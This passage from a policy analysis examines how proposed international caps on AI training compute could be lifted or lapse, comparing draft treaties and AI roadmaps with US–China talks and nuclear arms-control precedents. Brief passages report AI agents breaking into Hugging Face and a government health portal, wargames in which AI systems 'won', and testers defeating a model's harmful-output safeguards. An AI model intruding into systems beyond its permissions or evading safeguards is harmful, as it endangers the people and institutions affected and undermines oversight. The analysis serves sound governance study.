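The defender is right that Articles III and XIV specify who decides and how, which is more than most of the tightening roadmaps do. But lifting the halt depends on a judgement call, which is unreliable when two rivals each hold a veto. If an American company presented a strong safety case in 2040 while Chinese companies were still well behind, Beijing would have a reason to call the evidence unconvincing whatever its quality, because lifting the cap would let the American company pull further ahead. With criteria agreed beforehand, Beijing would at least have to explain a refusal. Without them, the halt could continue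 after the danger that justified it has passed.

The complaint about safety research raises a different problem, because a restriction can delay the condition for lifting it. One commenter accepted that the world might need to halt for decades but denied that it certainly would. They thought a ban on AI research would badly slow alignment research, which benefits from capable models to study, money, talent and computing power. A supporter of the halt replied that safety researchers who needed more computing power could petition the international body. Independent experts would check the claim, and the body could commission a data centre. Article IV's exceptions seem to allow this, but either Council member could refuse, so the researchers would depend on continued goodwill between the United States and China.

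Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems that are considerably stronger than today's, but still controllable, could do useful alignment research. Plan A's supporters think this is plausible, though one of them said he was not confident of it. If they are right, a strict cap delays the point at which it can safely be lifted. Scher and colleagues call relying on such systems a gamble. They argue that early human-level systems might be too weak to solve the alignment problem quickly, that stronger ones would be more dangerous to create, and that researchers might be unable to align or control either. If Scher and colleagues are right, the slow route is the only safe one, and restrictions would last several decades by default.

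According to the same supporter, if controlled AI systems failed to do the work, Plan A would switch to enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people could do it. This fallback covers only the research programme, so governments would still have to decide whether to keep, tighten or end limits on training during what would presumably be a long wait.

The supporter also preferred Plan A to a long halt because the political situation could change in many bad ways over thirty years. He said that he and his colleagues had run a number of wargames of such a regime, and that it often broke down. He added that states could make the regime harder to leave, which he strongly favoured. The wargames are weak evidence because his remark left out the number of games, the rules and the reasons for the breakdowns, and because people playing governments act on their own theories of how governments behave.

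Another player described two games. In one, an unusually competent US administration that was also unusually worried about AI led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. The pause held and the humans won easily. In the other, China took that role and the AI systems won easily. The player thought this was because China had less leverage, since the United States has more computing power and international influence. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that the proposer's bargaining power may matter as much as the clauses on duration.

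### Finke's criteria and seven types of condition

Finke plans for a harsher setting than Scher and colleagues do. He assumes that NATO members and China have signed the agreement, that a few countries with some ability to develop advanced AI have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. In this setting, states comply mainly to protect their reputations. Leaders fear AI about as much as leaders in the 1960s feared nuclear war, and they expect unrestricted development to bring much faster economic growth.

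He proposes four criteria for judging a relaxation condition, his term for a lifting condition. In order of importance in this setting, they are:

1. Accuracy: the condition holds only when the risks have really been dealt with, even if interested parties try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a state that changes its mind about the risks or benefits has a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition holds, and all signatories trust the evidence.
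4. Precedent: states have used something similar successfully before.

The ranking depends on the circumstances. Finke thinks leaders would care less about sovereignty, verifiability and precedent if they feared AI more. If the leading country were further ahead than the seven months he assumes, it could put more weight on accuracy.

The table gives his grades for seven types of condition. His criteria do not cover what happens if the condition is never met, so the last column is inferred from how each type works.

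| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | If the condition is never met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Limits stay unless all parties agree to end them |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | Cannot happen, because the date always arrives |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | Every party stays bound |
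| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Limits stay |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | Limits stay |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Limits stay |
| Deference to a later specification | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | Depends on the rule for the waiting period |

Finke grades the precedent for having no condition as medium in his summary but low in his discussion. His example of an agreement without a termination condition, the United Nations Charter, could probably support either grade.

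Preparedness scores highest on accuracy, the criterion he ranks first. He defines preparedness as progress in AI safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. The signatories could appoint a council of experts and ask it, for example, how likely AI would be to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments may not accept the answer, because one might care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and another might tolerate more risk than the experts do. A state that foresees such disagreements may refuse to sign if the council has the last word.

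Narrower technical tests would give the council less discretion, but they can be met too early. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been a condition for relaxing the cap, states would have relaxed it because of a safeguard that failed in wider testing.

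A condition based on incidents could go wrong in the other direction. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Having no incidents at all is therefore unlikely, so negotiators would have to agree on a tolerable number. Even a period with few incidents would be weak evidence that lifting the cap is safe, because the cap keeps more dangerous systems from being built.

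If AI developers expect an agreement with a fixed end date to lapse, they can spend its last years preparing to expand. Anyone who wants to influence the renewal also knows when to lobby. Finke still bases his recommendation on a fixed term, which he sees as a useful stopgap while experts work out something better.

### Five years, and then an agreement to extend

Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The conditions would need the parties' approval. He prefers this to letting the organisation decide alone, because it might choose conditions that are too lax or too strict. If the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may agree to extend the agreement by two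 years, or terminate it.

The extension thus needs agreement too. If the United States wants to resume training and China wants to keep the cap, the United States can reject every condition the organisation proposes and then refuse the extension. Finke does not say what happens if the parties agree neither to extend nor to terminate, but since the agreement "should end after 5 years", it appears to lapse by default. He also gives no rule for a second extension, so the agreement would presumably end after seven years at the latest unless the parties negotiated something new.

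By Romer and Rosenthal's logic, cautious governments might therefore accept lax conditions, whereas under the MIRI draft, governments eager to resume would have to make the concessions.

The agreement might also lapse because of a deadlock that nobody wanted. Finke expects signatories to have different beliefs about the risk, and experts could easily take more than seven years to agree on what counts as adequate preparedness. He suggests the parties could let a designated subset of signatories approve the move to the next phase, which would remove some vetoes. A similar rule for the extension would help more, because a majority that favoured caution could then keep the cap while talks continued.

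The five-year limit also applies only if the parties fail to agree on the conditions. If they agree on conditions in year five and nobody ever meets them, the cap presumably continues into the next phase, and Finke gives no end date for it. His agreement would then have much the same default as the MIRI draft, although a state could leave more easily.

Finke would let a party withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with twelve months in the MIRI draft. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 international agreements in a study he cites. Finke would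 leave the clause out if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, because states have used such clauses controversially in other treaties.

The notice periods differ because the drafters fear different things. Scher and colleagues worry most about a state that leaves in order to race, so they want a year in which to disable its chips. Finke worries that law-abiding states will be unable to leave while an outsider catches up. A cap that any major party can abandon in four months depends heavily on outsiders staying behind. That is probably a better reason to bring outsiders into the agreement than to shorten the notice.

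None of the treaties Finke surveyed contains criteria for its own end, so he had little precedent to draw on. AI companies already set necessary conditions for releasing a model, and he thinks they could help by turning these into sufficient conditions that a treaty could use. He also considers limiting dangerous capabilities directly, such as the ability to self-replicate or carry out cyberattacks without human help. These limits would need no lifting condition because safe systems could be built while they stayed in place. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Both proposals therefore cap compute and include some way of relaxing the cap later.

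### A yearly review and a twenty-year target

The draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil would also set a global cap on training compute. States could change the cap at a yearly review, but the old cap presumably stays in any year when they cannot agree. Their rule that doubt counts against the developer also makes the restrictions more likely to stay. Frequent reviews would make the cap easier to raise as well as to lower, and companies could lobby before each one.

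Miotti also leads ControlAI, an advocacy group that has published a plan called *A Narrow Path*. It has three phases:

- Phase 0, Safety: countries adopt laws and set up institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.
- Phase 1, Stability: international institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or development by rogue groups.
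- Phase 2, Flourishing: researchers build the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control, including ways to measure intelligence and to engineer systems that are safe by design.

ControlAI estimates that the measures would hold for twenty years if countries carried them out well, and it aims for a solution that lasts at least that long. The twenty years are not an expiry date, so in year 21 the national laws would presumably remain in force until governments repealed them, and the international system would continue on its own terms. In its summary of the plan, ControlAI does not specify a test for when the science in phase 2 is good enough to justify building more powerful AI, or who would make that judgement.

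The plan could also stall much earlier. Phase 0 depends on separate decisions by national governments, any of which could reverse its own. If the international institutions of phase 1 were never created, each country would have only its own ban and would worry more and more about the others. Countries with strict laws would then have a reason to loosen them before the others caught up. *A Narrow Path* starts with restrictions, but whether they last depends on a further step that no one has to take.

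| Proposal | What would loosen the limits | Who must agree | Date | If it never happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Suggested conditions only, such as a proven field of alignment research | All members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China | None, with reviews every three years | The halt continues |
| Finke, conditions not yet agreed | Conditions that a new organisation proposes | The parties, or possibly a designated subset | Five years, plus two if the parties agree | The agreement appears to lapse |
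| Finke, conditions agreed but not met | Adequate preparedness for rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval | The organisation judges whether the conditions are met | None | The cap presumably continues, with withdrawal on four months' notice |
| Miotti and Wasil, compute cap | A review of the threshold | The states | At least once a year | The old cap presumably stays |
| ControlAI, *A Narrow Path* | A mature science of controllable AI, with no stated test | National governments at first, then international institutions | 20 years, as a target rather than an expiry date | National laws presumably stay until governments repeal them |
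| Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox and its supporters describe it | Progress on alignment during a slowed period of development | The United States and China strike the deal | 2040 in the scenario | A switch to enhancing human intelligence, with the effect on the limits left open |

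## When no fallback is written: talks that go on indefinitely

Most roadmaps that start with loose rules begin with talks, and most have no rule for what happens if the talks produce nothing. The talks then tend to continue, because talking is all the parties have agreed to do.

### How a dialogue phase becomes permanent

In the invented roadmap, the notification phase begins once the five states have agreed on a form for reporting AI accidents. Suppose four of them accept a draft in the second year. The fifth state's companies are about a year behind the leaders, and the state expects them to catch up. It would rather not tell its rivals when those companies start large training runs, so it objects that the form defines "accident" too broadly.

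Because the states decide by consensus, the fifth state's objection is enough to block notification, even if it doesn't argue against notification itself or offer an alternative. The other four could start notifying one another, but they would learn nothing about the state that worries them, so they wait.

The fifth state loses nothing by waiting. The roadmap sets no date for the notification phase, so no government can call the fifth state late, and no penalty or stricter rule follows. The other states could apply pressure, such as export controls, but doing so would put at risk the talks, which are all they have.

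Meanwhile, officials set up a working group on definitions, exchange papers and fix the date of the next session. Ministers announce these steps as progress, and some of them are. The talks also reduce the pressure on the fifth state, because it is visibly taking part.

Talks can go on indefinitely without bad faith, since the definition under discussion might really be too broad. More than one state may also gain from delay. A leading state may like the current phase because its companies can train whatever they want, while a trailing state may like it because it has time to catch up. If both are confident about the race, neither pushes for the next phase.

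### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risks, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks the previous November. The officials issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and their governments held talks in September, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) both call the September talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although the two governments had also held AI talks 28 months earlier.

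At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, start a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and hold the next exchange by November, according to the White House account in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They did not publish a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely case. Each of these steps could delay the channel for years, even if neither government refused anything.

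The only date in those terms was the deadline for the next exchange. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, evidently of November, and Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the session as due that month. Whether the officials met on the 27th is unconfirmed.

Trump and Xi had already talked about AI on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports pledges of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when they would be negotiated or how they would be applied.

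The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

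### Both governments' positions on slowing AI

Neither government has proposed slowing AI development. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same position. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also called for care. A day or two later he promised guardrails, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations. The guardrails may be a real change, but the announcement included no terms, so it is weak evidence of one.

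Bessent has been more consistent. He wants the two countries to compare how they test models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. He also says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

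Xi talks more about safety. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times, reports that he asked both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. A government could do both while its companies develop AI as fast as they can. China also opposes the chip restrictions, which are the main constraint on its own AI development.

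Both governments may prefer the dialogue to anything that comes after it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest September results might be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The two governments have not defined a next phase, but commentators have suggested some. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, carried by Wallstreetcn, the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian expected the November session to take up shared grades of AI risk and rules on which incidents to report and how quickly. It also wanted consequences for a government that fails to report. A person close to the Chinese negotiators said time had been very short in September, so both sides left the specific questions for November. The Caixin column suggests that the talks move on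 to what developers must do before they release a system.

Adopting any of these ideas would be progress, but so far none specifies what would trigger it, who would decide, or a fallback, and the only deadline was for holding a meeting. UDN reports that officials are also preparing the AI talks within the two countries' trade consultations. This gives both sides a reason to keep meeting, but a dispute over tariffs or minerals could interrupt the AI talks.

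### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 by resolution 79/325. The Dialogue is open to all member states, and companies, researchers and advocacy groups can also take part. Its mandate is to exchange practices, discuss reports from a new independent scientific panel and help make national rules compatible. Camelli and de Mooij explain that it meets for two days a year alongside existing conferences. The first session was due in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in May 2027.

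The Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, provides for a high-level review in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The review could change the Dialogue's mandate. But the Dialogue is annual and has no end date, so if member states cannot agree on a change, they can go on meeting.

A forum that was never meant to negotiate has not failed if it produces no limits. The risk is that governments treat it as the place where limits are being worked out. Camelli and de Mooij warned against letting the first session shrink to two days of scripted national statements, which could easily happen in a forum with no decisions to make. Their proposed roadmap would give the forum something to finish, but member states would have to adopt the roadmap first.

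### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has a much clearer trigger for taking effect than any of the AI talks. It opened for signature in September 1996, and under Article XIV it enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so they include every country then thought able to build a bomb.

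Each of the 44 therefore has a veto. India said before the text was finished that it would not sign. It also prevented the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva that had negotiated the treaty, from adopting the text by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. India could not block adoption there, but its place on the list still let it block entry into force.

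At the end of 2025, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. The US Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999. Nearly 180 other states had ratified, but the treaty cannot enter into force without the missing nine.

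The treaty has a written procedure for delay, but it only provides for conferences. If the treaty is not in force three years after opening for signature, the states that have ratified it can call a conference to decide, by consensus, how to speed up ratification. They can do this again on later anniversaries until the treaty enters into force. They have met roughly every two years since 1999, but these conferences cannot drop a state from the list.

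In November 1996, without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build the monitoring system, which they fund. The planned network has 337 stations and laboratories that record tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. About nine in ten were finished by 2025. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, and signatories receive its data. The main thing missing is on-site inspection, which cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

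This is probably the most useful part of the precedent for an AI roadmap, because a cap might be blocked for decades while inspectors still learned to count chips and check training runs. The test ban also shows the limit of this approach, since a government can detect a test and still have no right to send inspectors to the site. The delay has also been easier to tolerate than a delayed compute cap would be, because most nuclear-armed states already had working weapons and chose to stop testing.

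### The fissile-material talks

The Conference on Disarmament was also supposed to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material (highly enriched uranium and plutonium) for nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1993. In 1995 the Conference agreed on a negotiating mandate, which the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon had worked out. The mandate left open whether the treaty would cover material that states had already produced.

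Leaving that out made agreement on the mandate possible but did not settle the dispute. Pakistan has less material than India and argues that a ban on future production alone would lock in India's advantage. A committee began work in August 1998 and met for only a few weeks. For years afterwards, China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States resisted. In 2009 the Conference adopted a programme of work that included the negotiations, but Pakistan blocked the arrangements for carrying it out and has opposed the talks since.

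All 65 members must agree on the Conference's programme, so one government can prevent negotiations from starting. While it does so, it can keep producing the material that the treaty would ban, as Pakistan has. Delay thus narrows the gap that Pakistan complains about. India has also kept producing, although it does not block the talks.

The Conference still meets for 24 weeks a year but has not completed a treaty since the test ban in 1996. Between 2014 and 2018, two UN expert groups discussed definitions, verification and the treatment of existing stocks, and wrote reports that negotiators could use.

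Without a treaty requiring it, the United States, Russia, Britain and France have all declared that they stopped producing fissile material for weapons. They already had plenty, so they gave up little by stopping. An AI company with a comfortable lead might similarly agree to pause, but no state has found a way to stockpile AI progress and then stop needing more.

### A rule for a blocked change of phase

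In April 1962 the United States gave a disarmament conference in Geneva an *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament in a Peaceful World*. It would have abolished national armies in three stages, leaving only forces for internal order. The first two stages would last three years each. An international disarmament organisation would supervise the disarmament, and the major powers would have permanent seats on its Control Council.

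Before the end of the first phase, the Control Council would review whether three conditions held:

- The parties had carried out all their first-phase commitments.
- Preparations for the second phase were complete.
- All militarily significant states had joined the treaty.

A permanent member that thought a condition had not been met could say so and ask for more time, with extensions totaling no more than three months. If a permanent member still objected after that, the question would go to a special session of the UN Security Council, and the second phase would begin if the Council found that the conditions had been met.

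This rule is better than those in most of the AI roadmaps because it specifies a trigger and who decides, limits the delay and sends disputes to another body. It also makes delay more awkward. Unlike the fifth state in the invented roadmap, an objecting government would have to claim that one of three listed conditions was unmet and defend that claim before the Security Council.

The last step is weak because the United States and the Soviet Union both had a veto in the Security Council, so either could block the second phase there too. The outline does not cover what happens if the Security Council cannot decide. Presumably the first-phase reductions would have stayed in place while the two powers argued. The parties never tested this procedure, because neither the American outline nor a rival Soviet draft became a treaty.

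The United States and China still have that veto, so an AI roadmap that copied the 1962 procedure would refer a deadlock to a body that either country can block. The roadmap would need to state which phase applies if that body fails to decide.

### What two years of delay cost

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, counted as the time a skilled person would need. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*) and the AI company Anthropic (*When AI builds itself*) both estimated that this length doubles about every four months.

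If progress continues at that rate, the growth during a delay is

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year stall in talks. Models that could manage one-hour tasks when the talks stalled would have successors that manage 64-hour tasks, or about eight working days, when the talks resumed. At the same rate, task length would grow 128-fold over the 28 months between the Geneva meeting and the September 2026 dialogue, and nearly sixfold over the ten months between the first two sessions of the UN Global Dialogue.

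The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR, the US nonprofit that developed the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025. At that rate, the increase over two years is about elevenfold. The trend could slow. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could yet confirm a 64-fold rise from today's best models. The tasks are mostly in software, and danger does not rise in proportion to how long a model can work.

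Delay does not cause all of this growth, either. Models would improve just as fast under a next phase that only required states to give notice of large training runs. The calculation shows how different the models would be by the time the next phase first applied to them. Officials who spend two years agreeing on how to test for a dangerous capability may end up with tests for systems that companies have already replaced.

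Delay did less harm in the nuclear talks than it would in AI talks. Each year without a fissile-material treaty adds some uranium and plutonium to a few countries' stocks, but those stocks don't double every four months.

### The case for letting talks run

Talks that never reach the next phase can still be worth having. A hotline, for example, is useful in an emergency even if no compute cap follows. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. They would have a better chance if their officials already knew whom to call. Triolo thinks such a channel could stay useful when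 relations are tense, provided that both sides protect the sensitive information they share through it.

Talks also help each government learn what the other fears. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considers a conversation about risks the most realistic short-term goal. Ending the talks because they had produced no limits would remove this benefit and put little pressure on a government that is content without them.

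The strongest evidence that patience can be worthwhile comes from the nuclear test ban. In 1976 the disarmament forum in Geneva set up a group of scientists to study how countries could share earthquake station data to detect nuclear tests. The group kept working while political talks on a full ban broke down and stayed stalled through the 1980s, and it ran international trials of its methods. When governments began negotiating in 1994, much of the technical basis for the monitoring network already existed. Talks on the ozone layer, by contrast, moved from research to limits in only two years.

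These successes depended on work that continued between political meetings. The US–China dialogue could do similar work on defining an incident and on shared tests for new models, even if neither government wants a cap. The 2024 Geneva meeting produced no working group, and that kind of contact did not continue under the next president.

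## Sunset clauses: agreements that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause sets a date on which an agreement, or one of its restrictions, ends unless the parties renew it. Drafters could add one to keep talks from running on for decades, or to reassure a wary government that a compute cap won't bind it for good. The effect depends on what the clause requires for renewal, and existing treaties contain three quite different rules:

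- Expiry unless all renew. The agreement ends if any party withholds its consent. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ended this way in February 2026.
- Renewal unless someone objects. The agreement continues by itself until a party formally opposes it, as in the fisheries agreement for the central Arctic Ocean.
- A conference that may choose only how long to continue. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required one after 25 years, and its members met in 1995.

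### New START and expiry by silence

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Under Article XIV, it lasted ten years from February 2011. If either side raised the question of an extension, the two had to consider it together, and they could extend the treaty by no more than five years. TASS, the Russian state news agency, describes this as a single extension. The article has no rule for a case in which only one side wants to extend, so the treaty then expires on schedule.

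New START nearly expired in 2021. The Congressional Research Service (2026) recounts that American and Russian officials met several times in 2020 to discuss a follow-on agreement, including possible limits on Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover. Those talks failed. *U.S. Extends New START Nuclear Treaty With Russia as Rifts Rise* (Tandon, 2021) reported that Joe Biden, who took office on 20 January 2021, agreed to the full five-year extension with only days to spare. Biden did not need the Senate's approval because it had already approved the extension clause along with the rest of the treaty. If New START had taken effect three weeks earlier in 2011, it would have reached its end date during Donald Trump's first term and might well have lapsed.

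By 2026 the parties to New START had used up the treaty's extension. A further term would have required a new agreement, so the only quick option was an informal one. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Because the treaty expired on 5 February, Washington could let the limits end by not replying, without having to reject the offer or defend a rejection.

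American officials had arguments for letting the treaty expire. It did not cover tactical weapons, of which Russia has many more, or bind China, whose arsenal is growing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, adds that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so the United States would have been binding itself alone. That overstates the problem. Russia's suspension of its participation ended the exchange of data, but the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* cites a high-confidence American assessment that Russia had not exceeded the limits on any large scale.

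### What the two sides have observed since

On 11 February 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the old numerical limits for as long as the United States did. The United States has made no matching public promise. Liang reports that the two sides discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that his country had spare nuclear capacity it could use if the president ordered it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Садитесь, тройка!* that the two countries now have no tacit understanding on limits and are not discussing one.

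The limits therefore survive only as a Russian promise that depends on American conduct. In *Expiration of New START* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2026), Lavikainen argues that governments should view even that offer with suspicion. Russia's compliance is also hard to check. The two sides stopped inspecting each other's bases in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile. In March 2026 the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile carrying two re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads (Defense Daily, *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*). A test does not add warheads to deployed missiles, so it is not evidence that the United States has exceeded the old limits.

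The expiry also has not produced the "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" that Trump said he wanted. On 1 October, Putin said Russia was willing to negotiate but had received no answer to its proposals, according to Vedomosti's *Путин: Россия готова возобновить диалог по стратегическим вооружениям* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no time frame and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that such talks would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

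### SALT I outlived its own end date

Governments can keep observing limits informally after an agreement expires. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for their land- and submarine-based missiles. Under Article VIII, it would last five years unless the two sides replaced it sooner with a more complete agreement. They had not replaced it when it expired on 3 October 1977, but shortly before then each government had announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement as long as the other showed similar restraint.

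SALT II, the replacement for the SALT I interim agreement, was signed in 1979, but Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the treaty never took effect. Both sides still said they would not undercut the SALT limits. Ronald Reagan kept this policy until 1986, when he accused the Soviet Union of violations and abandoned it. The informal arrangement had lasted nearly nine years, while the interim agreement had lasted five. The United States and Russia made a similar informal arrangement after START I expired in December 2009, which lasted the 14 months they took to finish and ratify New START.

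The 1977 arrangement had advantages that Russia's 2025 offer lacked. Both governments were negotiating a successor and wanted to protect the talks. Each could count the other's launchers by satellite without permission. Neither was worried about a third country catching up, as the United States now is about China.

The expiry of a compute cap would probably look more like that of New START in 2026 than that of the SALT I Interim Agreement in 1977. Satellite images may show a large data centre, but not how many operations a training run inside it used. If inspections lapsed along with the cap, each side would have to trust that the other was still observing the limit. Drafters who expect to need an informal extension could give the inspection system a later end date than the cap, so that the parties could still check each other while they negotiated.

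### The Arctic agreement and renewal by silence

Ten parties, including the United States, Russia, China and the European Union, signed the Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean in 2018. It keeps commercial fishing fleets out of about 2.8 million square kilometres of mostly frozen sea while the parties study the fish stocks and decide whether the area needs a body to manage them. It took effect on 25 June 2021.

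Article 13 keeps the agreement in force for 16 years, until June 2037, and then for successive five-year periods unless a party formally objects. A party can object at the last meeting before a period ends or in writing at least six months before it ends. If no party objects in time, the fishing restrictions continue until 2042. New START, by contrast, would have expired in early 2021 if its parties had not agreed to extend it.

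A government that wants the restrictions to end must openly object and lose some goodwill, but a single objection ends the agreement for every party. A party can also withdraw under Article 12 at any time on six months' notice, which leaves the others bound. A state that wanted to send its trawlers north while its rivals stayed home would do better to withdraw. It would have a reason to object only if it wanted the agreement to end for everyone.

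If negotiators copied Article 13 into a compute cap, the cap would stay in force through a deadlock over the criteria for lifting it, whereas a cap with the five-year term that Finke recommends would probably lapse. One determined government could still end the cap by objecting to its extension. Some government would be much likelier to object than under the Arctic agreement, because a cap would restrict AI companies' large existing businesses. The Arctic parties gave up very little, since nobody was fishing commercially in the area when they signed.

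### The 1995 conference and a choice without an exit

Early drafts of the NPT had unlimited duration. Italy and West Germany, among others, did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever when nobody could predict how the treaty would affect their civilian nuclear industries. The final text of 1968 was a compromise. Under Article X, a majority of the parties would decide at a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more additional fixed periods. Ending the treaty was not among the options.

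A state that wanted to end the treaty could at most argue for one short extension, after which the treaty would presumably lapse. The article had no rule for a conference at which neither option won a majority. Lawyers debated beforehand whether the treaty would end in that case or stay in force until the parties chose.

The conference opened in New York in April 1995, with 178 parties to the treaty. The nuclear-armed members and their allies wanted indefinite extension. Eleven states, including Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria, proposed rolling 25-year periods, each following automatically unless a majority decided otherwise. That would have given states without nuclear weapons another chance to bargain in 2020. Canada collected more than 100 sponsors for indefinite extension, which needed 90 votes.

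Supporters could have forced a vote, but a split would have weakened the treaty. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, instead put together a package, drawing on South African proposals. The members adopted it without a vote on 11 May. In return for indefinite extension, they agreed to:

- hold stronger reviews every five years, with preparatory meetings in between
- complete a nuclear test ban no later than 1996
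- begin negotiations at once on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and conclude them early
- make systematic and progressive efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals
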